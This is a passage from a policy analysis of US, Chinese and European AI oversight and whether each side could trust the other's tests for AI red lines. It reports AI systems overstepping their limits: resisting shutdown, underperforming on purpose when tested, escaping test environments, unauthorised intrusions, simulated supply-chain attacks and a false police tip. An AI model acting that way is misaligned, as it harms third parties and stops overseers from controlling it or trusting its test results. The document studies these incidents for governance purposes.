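Companies also have to check their training data. They must reject any source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the finished training data, at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

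The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to copy itself, gain power, help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive its testers. A question about explosives or hacking could fall under terrorism, national security or the catch-all category of other illegal content. The company that compiles the question bank largely decides whether to include any such question.

The pass mark would be a poor fit for red lines even if the question banks covered them. A model can give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and still pass. A risk with the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply only about ten of the 1,000 questions drawn, so a model that failed all of them would lose about one percentage point. An average score makes sense for offensive remarks, where each bad answer does limited harm, but an official can learn very little from it about cyberattacks, where one success may be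 enough to cause serious harm. Questions alone also can't show whether a model can break into a network.

Some clauses cover ordinary cybersecurity and require developers to look for back doors in the model, audit the software they build on, and watch for malicious inputs. These precautions protect the model from attackers but do not measure the harm it could cause others.

All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected officials to put content first in their own tests as well. Two years later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still focused primarily on information security and content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Whether or not that argument is right, a high score for avoiding subversive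 content gives an American official no evidence about any of the five red lines.

### What Beijing has added on frontier risks

Chinese officials worry about the dangers the red lines are meant to prevent. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework published under CAC guidance in September 2024 included the possibility that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

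The Chinese scholar Zheng Youde cited the current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), for its overlap with Western concerns. The framework draws on industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, while others did worse on purpose when they detected a test. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less dependable, which is the concern behind the scientists' red line on deception. The framework also describes agents that resort to a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task. Some of the dangers it lists would not count as safety risks in Washington, such as export controls by "certain countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software.

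The framework shows what officials are thinking about more than what developers have to do. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that its data and technology centre took part. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and the later versions continue the series.

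| Red line | Covered by the 31 test risks? | Where it appears in Chinese risk documents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No | Replication in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, self-improvement in the 2026 one |
| Power seeking | No | Models that take system privileges and outside resources without permission |
| Assisting weapon development | Not by name, though questions on terrorism or national security might touch on it | Biological risks, which the CAC flagged in 2026 |
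| Cyberattacks | Not by name, and no test of a model's ability to attack | Autonomous attacks and the spread of attack skills |
| Deception | No | Models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities |

The entry on biological risks comes from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 Chinese and American documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But two governments can agree on a list of dangers while neither tests for them in a way the other would accept.

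The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to the user. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has since proposed eight standards for agents, including one on security testing. They mainly address near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, with some attention to limits on autonomy.

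Other additions are further from the red lines. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the latest revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a new compulsory assessment by the CAC, but it is for AI companions with many users, such as a million registered accounts.

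No Chinese rule in force by early December 2026 appears to have required developers to test for the five red lines. Officials were planning standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, gives no timetable.

A filing should therefore barely change the 10 percent risk in the previous section's worked example, even if the regulator is entirely honest.

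### Models the public never uses

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. A company that trains a model and uses it only in its own laboratory has no such service to file. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of them, and Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions never meant to put their models online.

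Products for business customers generally face lower hurdles, but some industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include these products. Companies could also launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home.

The CAC's tests come after training, just before launch, but a model could copy itself or speed up its own development earlier, while still in the laboratory.

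A recent Chinese release shows how the most capable version of a model might avoid public scrutiny. The state newspaper Global Times reported that MiniMax found its M4 model could break cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). M4 also escaped a test environment by combining several software flaws, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions.

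A responsible developer should hold back dangerous capabilities, and MiniMax deserves credit for disclosing them. But a filing for the public version would contain no information about the restricted version, which would most concern a foreign government. The restricted version may not need a filing at all if only a few institutions use it.

### What outsiders can see

The public part of a filing has never contained much. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first batch of filings under the recommendation rules. Most entries were a single page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo, for instance, explained that its list of popular searches adds up measures of searching, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this.

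Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual for companies. Its screenshots showed non-public fields where a company must name each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. The registry did not appear to give officials direct access to the algorithm or its code. Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC could always understand what it received. In one reported meeting, employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language.

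The later filing for generative AI improves on this because officials can try the chatbot themselves. But a user account gives them only the finished product with its filters on, and would not by itself let them remove the safeguards, inspect the model's internals or train it further to bring out a hidden ability.

Chinese developers publish few safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others privately, but an American official has no way to tell whether a model did well in a private test or was never tested.

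Foreign testers sometimes learn things that are not in the filings. For example, The Straits Times reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026.

### Chinese tests outside the filing system

The best Chinese evidence about red lines comes from laboratories that have no role in approving products. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models in seven risk areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. These areas cover most of what the scientists put in their red lines. The evaluation concluded that no model had crossed the laboratory's own red lines, although some had passed the lower thresholds it uses as early warnings.

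Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its willingness to publish bad news makes its reports more credible, but it cannot keep a model off the market, and its warning does not oblige the CAC to act.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its own assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If participation is voluntary, companies with the most to hide can stay out, so a good CAICT result would be some evidence about the model tested but little evidence about Chinese models in general.

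Western officials looking for a counterpart to their safety institutes will find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. They saw few signs that it would test models itself, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. A reassurance from CnAISDA would therefore not count as a certificate in the sense used here.

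Some of its members do run tests, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests cover issues ranging from whether a model harms China's image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

These bodies could still become part of the official system. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, China's computer emergency response centre, a police ministry research institute and a national information security evaluation centre. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. His proposal is similar to the one the scientists made in Venice,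 and it suggests that at least some influential Chinese experts want other countries to accept their test results.

Companies have also made promises. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the developer Zhipu AI joined the corporate pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Chinese regulators did not impose these commitments, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that broke one.

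The Asia Society found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a duty to comply with rules rather than a research priority. If so, adding red-line tests to the filing standard might change their behaviour more than further voluntary pledges would. Several interviewees also blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave developers with less computing power for testing. The interviewees have an interest in making that argument, but large-scale testing does use a lot of computing power.

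### Whom the regulators answer to

The CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cyberspace affairs, which Xi Jinping heads. No minister, court or legislature stands between the regulator and the party leadership, though American or European law might require one. This makes the CAC strong when Chinese leaders want a company punished. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. Financial regulators likewise stopped the huge share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, days before it was due in November 2020.

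Didi and Ant were among the most powerful companies in China, so an AI developer's size would not protect it from a determined government. But the government acted against both companies after open friction with the authorities. Didi had listed its shares in New York despite officials' concerns, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in a speech. Enforcement of AI rules tends to come in campaigns that follow political priorities, and is uneven between them. A foreign official can infer from this record that Beijing can stop a breach it dislikes, but not that it looks for breaches consistently.

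In AI, the priority so far has been content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the stricter enforcement of 2026 to labelling requirements for AI-generated material and to rules for particular sectors. Chambers reports that the CAC can take unfiled services offline, especially if they are popular or generate illegal material, and that the founder of one service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content. None of these penalties involved a model that had crossed one of the scientists' red lines.

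Local leaders in China advance partly by delivering growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Provincial offices might therefore help a favoured local company with its paperwork or delay an awkward inspection. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities.

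Provincial offices now handle much of the routine work of China's AI filing and assessment system. Shanghai alone has registered 211 generative AI services (TechNode, *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211*, 2026). There is no public evidence that any of these offices has covered up a dangerous model, but one that did would be deceiving China's central government as well as the United States.

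Local protection is therefore one of the few weaknesses that both governments would want to fix. Beijing could send its own testers and also use the party committees inside many technology companies, whose members might hear of a dangerous result before any regulator does. Americans may dislike relying on party officials, but these officials would also want to stop a breach that Beijing had not approved.

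### Competence instead of independence

Proposals for AI treaties often call for national regulators that are free from political control. China is very unlikely to create one, and a treaty that required one would probably produce an agency that was independent only on paper. It may be more realistic to ask China for a competent regulator whose work can be verified, with enough qualified staff, tests that can find the forbidden abilities, and records that outsiders can check.

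China's civil nuclear industry is the most encouraging precedent. Its regulators belong to party-led ministries, yet IAEA inspectors work alongside them, and the industry has a good reputation for safety. The inspectors can check much of the work themselves, so they do not need to believe that their Chinese colleagues could defy the Party.

A more competent AI regulator would fix the most obvious fault in China's current system, which is that it does not check whether models cross the red lines. Competence would not help if the leadership ordered the regulator to pass a model.

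Verifiability could help against such an order, but only if outsiders saw more than they do now. A foreign official would need to know at least which tests the regulator ran and how the model performed. Checking that information might require some access to the model itself, which both governments hoped to avoid by relying on each other's regulators. The nuclear precedent is limited too, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of its civilian plants to offer for international inspection and does not offer its weapons programme.

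## What American, British and European oversight checks

A Chinese official asking the same questions about Western oversight would find nearly the opposite pattern. American and British testers look for some of the dangers in the scientists' red lines, but they can't keep a model off the market. The European Commission has had that power only since August 2026. Most of the developers that Beijing has reason to worry about are in the United States, which publishes very little about what its testers find.

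### Voluntary testing in Washington

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, writes that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which bear on two of the five red lines. It is also hard to tell which developers take part. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 6 May 2026 and later took the announcement down, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

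President Trump added a more secretive check with an executive order on 2 June. He asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, runs classified benchmarks for these reviews, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). But the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order would not stop a developer from releasing a model even if the NSA found that it could attack banks unaided.

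The NSA's role would both reassure and worry Beijing. The agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks, so its tests are probably demanding. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and would have an obvious use for a model that crossed the red line. Because the benchmarks are classified, Washington would struggle to show Beijing the evidence behind a good result.

The order gives the Treasury the lead role in a clearinghouse. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the department's core competencies. Treasury Secretary Bessent also represents the United States in the AI talks with China, so Chinese negotiators may face a department that has a formal role in American oversight but few people who could explain the tests.

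The White House finished its framework for the reviews in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. That month Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". A rival government has even less reason than the public to accept them on that basis.

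### Legal duties in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties that federal law does not. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

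Two parts of the law should interest Beijing. Developers have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which China's filing system would miss. The law also comes closer than any other American rule to the scientists' red line on deception, because developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and substantially increases the risk of catastrophe.

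But SB 53 sets no maximum level of danger. A developer can comply by honestly describing weak tests and running them as described. The summaries and incident reports are confidential, and the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. The law does protect employees who report catastrophic risks, which a government with something to hide would avoid doing. However, the law is weaker evidence of Washington's intentions because California passed it and the president opposes such laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that Trump signed an order in December 2025 that seeks to counter state regulation of AI.

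### The Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents and, through its AI Office, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

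A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Signatories assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They report their findings to the AI Office before putting a model on the market, and the public sees at most a summary.

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese ones. Beijing could therefore compare how the AI Office treats an American developer with how it treats DeepSeek, which neither CAISI nor the Cyberspace Administration of China makes possible. But the Act excludes AI built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale, when several of the 2026 accidents happened.

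| Red line | CAISI's tests | British institute's tests | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Not a stated focus | Skills a model would need to copy itself | Part of loss of control | Covered if the model could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe |
| Power seeking | Not a stated focus | Partly, through simulations of unsanctioned attacks | Part of loss of control | As above |
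| Assisting weapon development | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical | Also radiological and nuclear | Also radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, including attacks on simulated company networks | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Deception | Not a stated focus | Research on models that do badly on purpose | Part of loss of control | Developers must report the most serious cases |

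The two columns on the right list assessments that developers carry out themselves, so a Chinese official can't treat them as evidence that a government has tested anything.

### The British institute's hardest cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the most useful evidence. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal right to examine models, but developers let it test unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. Its report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models shows how much this access can reveal.

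The test used a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test aimed to find out whether a model can autonomously discover and exploit a route into such a network.

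Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
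|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

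In this test, nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The safeguards were also off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. AISI has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too, so an official in Beijing should not draw any conclusion from the lack of results for Anthropic or Google.

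### Capability or compliance

The evaluation is strong evidence that two American models have a dangerous ability, but it contains no finding of compliance for either. A strict reader could conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards has crossed the scientists' red line on cyberattacks or come very close to it.

OpenAI could reply that the line should apply to the product people can use. The company withheld GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the public, much as MiniMax did with its M4 model. If the line does apply only to the public product, AISI's result doesn't show whether OpenAI complied. To find out, testers would have to attack the safeguards on the public version and establish who can use the unrestricted one. AISI does some of this work. Its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, included an assessment of safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5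 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But a Chinese official would probably worry most about an American agency using the unrestricted version, which safeguards on a public product can't prevent.

For statistical reasons, too, such tests are better at exposing an ability than at ruling one out. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, testers can infer with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 12 independent runs in a row 28 percent of the time. Testers would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent, and even then they would only have tested the model with their own tools and instructions. A low success rate can still matter, because an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success.

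Another AISI evaluation comes closer to measuring what a model tends to do. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute gave it cyber exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside them. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the test could not harm a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, pushed such code into simulated open-source projects, and carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026).

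Nobody had told the model to do this, so the result is relevant to loss of control as well as hacking skill. However, AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and a model might behave differently if it suspected it was in a simulation.

Beijing has good reason to believe both findings. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, and Britain is a close American ally, so it would have been easier for the institute to say nothing. For the same reasons, Beijing would have more cause to doubt a reassuring report from AISI.

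AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published its results at the start of December. Anyone abroad who relied on the public report learned the result about two weeks after the model went on sale.

China has little opportunity to question the methods behind these reports. Western governments compare their testing work in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and CnAISDA, the counterpart that Chinese institutions founded three months later, has not joined.

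### Whose side the American testers are on

CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and enforces the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found them less capable than leading American models and far easier to misuse, and it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A Chinese official could easily see the evaluation as advertising for American companies.

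The findings may still be right. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Chinese researchers can repeat much of CAISI's work and point out mistakes. They can't do the same for a favourable CAISI report on a closed American model, so China can check CAISI's evidence about Chinese models more easily than its evidence about American ones.

The US government is also an important customer of the companies whose models CAISI tests. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A bad test result could delay a model that the armed forces want, and a dangerous ability might make the model more attractive to them. There is no public evidence that CAISI has changed a result for this reason, but Beijing could not rule it out, just as Washington could not rule out similar pressure on a Chinese regulator.

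The centre's recent history makes such pressure seem more plausible. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

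The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier.

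Some critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be right, because an American tester close to the president would be better placed to stop a dangerous release, but Beijing would have more reason to doubt its reassurances. The Chinese regulator's strength and lack of independence likewise both come from its closeness to the Party leadership.

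Detailed Chinese assessments of the Western institutes are hard to find. Zheng Youde is interested in American testing methods and the CCTV post demands third-party audits, but neither treats CAISI's work as evidence that American developers stay within limits. CAISI has also been silent since the summer, so Chinese readers have had little new to assess.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

The June executive order gave the government no authority to block a launch, but Washington has other ways to control a model. That month it ordered limits on foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Access returned in July, and by then the government was involved in how Anthropic released its models.

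The episode is good evidence that the US government can interfere with a leading company's product when it wants to. An American official could use it to answer the Chinese complaint that Washington doesn't restrain its developers. But the order was mainly about who could use the models. Limiting them to Americans would have reduced the danger of foreign misuse but left any forbidden ability intact, so it would not have restored compliance with a red line that prohibits the ability itself.

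Beijing could draw the more worrying conclusion that Washington values these models enough to treat them like strategic technology. A government that values them this way has a stronger motive to keep a dangerous ability than one that sees only a hazard. The order was therefore evidence against an uncontrolled release but also, to some extent, evidence for a state-backed breach of the red lines.

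Security restrictions meant to keep a dangerous model away from rivals also make it harder for them to find out how dangerous it is. A Chinese tester can learn something about an American model by using it as an ordinary customer, although Anthropic has already barred companies under Chinese control from its services. If the US government cuts off all foreign users, testers in third countries can't do this either.

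### What the testers missed

Several American models acted outside their instructions on real systems in 2026, and the public record suggests that company staff usually noticed before any government did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

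Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of records that also involved internet access. In August, staff gathering material for the independent evaluator METR came across those records and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else of similar severity.

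So an incident went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was looking for such cases. CAISI could have tested the finished model perfectly and still missed it, because the fault was in how the developer and its partner ran their tests.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

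On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

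The false tip did not cross a red line, and it would almost certainly not count as a critical incident under SB 53. It should still worry anyone who relies on Western oversight. The government tests focus on the most capable models and the most serious dangers, while this was a small model doing a routine job. If a developer can take months to notice that its model has contacted the police, it could also be slow to notice something stealthier and more serious.

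British government testers have also had an accident. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. A Chinese official might reasonably doubt the institute's precautions, but should give more weight to its willingness to report failures.

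The Commission responded by asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October 2026, citing Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, Europe's strongest regulator could withdraw a model from sale but might have no authority over an accident during the developer's own tests. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other systems before the Commission sent its questions, so it was following up on known failures rather than discovering them.

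### Courts, the press and legislatures

Defenders of Western oversight can answer that others also scrutinise AI companies and their regulators. A Chinese official knows about CAISI's missing director, the unpublished framework and the White House's growing role because American journalists reported them. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic openly, and SB 53 protects employees who come forward. China has fewer such channels, and its journalists could hardly investigate the Cyberspace Administration like this.

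This argument has some force, especially for state-backed breaches. A certificate can't reduce the risk of such breaches if the government controls the regulator, but controlling every journalist, judge and employee is harder. In the earlier example, where half the breaches were state-backed, the risk after a certificate was 7.3 percent. Suppose outsiders would expose three in ten certified state-backed breaches within a year. If they exposed nothing that year, the risk would fall to about 5.9 percent. Three in ten is a guess, though, and the risk would fall only after a year, when the developer would probably have replaced the model already.

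The record of 2026 is less encouraging than the theory. Anthropic's incidents became public mainly because Anthropic disclosed them. Journalists could report that the White House was keeping its testing framework secret, but foreigners could not learn from those reports whether the tests were any good. In August, Congress asked about CAISI's missing reports, and in November the centre was still not publishing. Courts usually act after someone has been harmed and sued, whereas a limit on a model's abilities is meant to prevent harm.

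Secrecy weakens these outside checks most where Beijing would need them. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so an employee who revealed a failed test to a newspaper could go to prison. Even in an open society, a secret programme can last for years. From 2006 a secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to the press. In 2015 Congress voted to end it.

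## What happened when states relied on foreign regulators in other fields

Governments have long had to decide how far to trust foreign regulators on matters such as company accounts, uranium, nuclear tests, germ warfare and airliners. The closest parallel to AI oversight is the dispute between the United States and China over who may inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. It lasted more than a decade, and China initially argued that the United States should rely on Chinese inspectors.

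### Who may inspect a Chinese auditor

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers from some of a firm's past audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not repeat the audits. The law also covers foreign auditors. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech by a PCAOB board member, explains that the law's drafters thought an exemption would leave "a significant loophole".

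Chinese officials refused access to inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, in 2010, according to Clifford Chance's *SEC Releases a Provisional List of Companies That Have Engaged Auditors* (2022). They cited the protection of state secrets. A Chinese rule from 2009 required either that Chinese regulators carry out most on-site inspections of companies listed abroad or that foreign regulators rely on the Chinese results.

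The refusal soon hindered a fraud investigation. In 2011 Deloitte's Shanghai affiliate resigned as auditor of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York, after finding that the company's bank records were false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked for the working papers, and Deloitte replied that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over. In 2012 the SEC charged the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms with failing to produce documents, and later settled the case. A 2013 memorandum allowed some exchange of audit documents, but Clifford Chance notes that it was not binding and applied only in certain circumstances.

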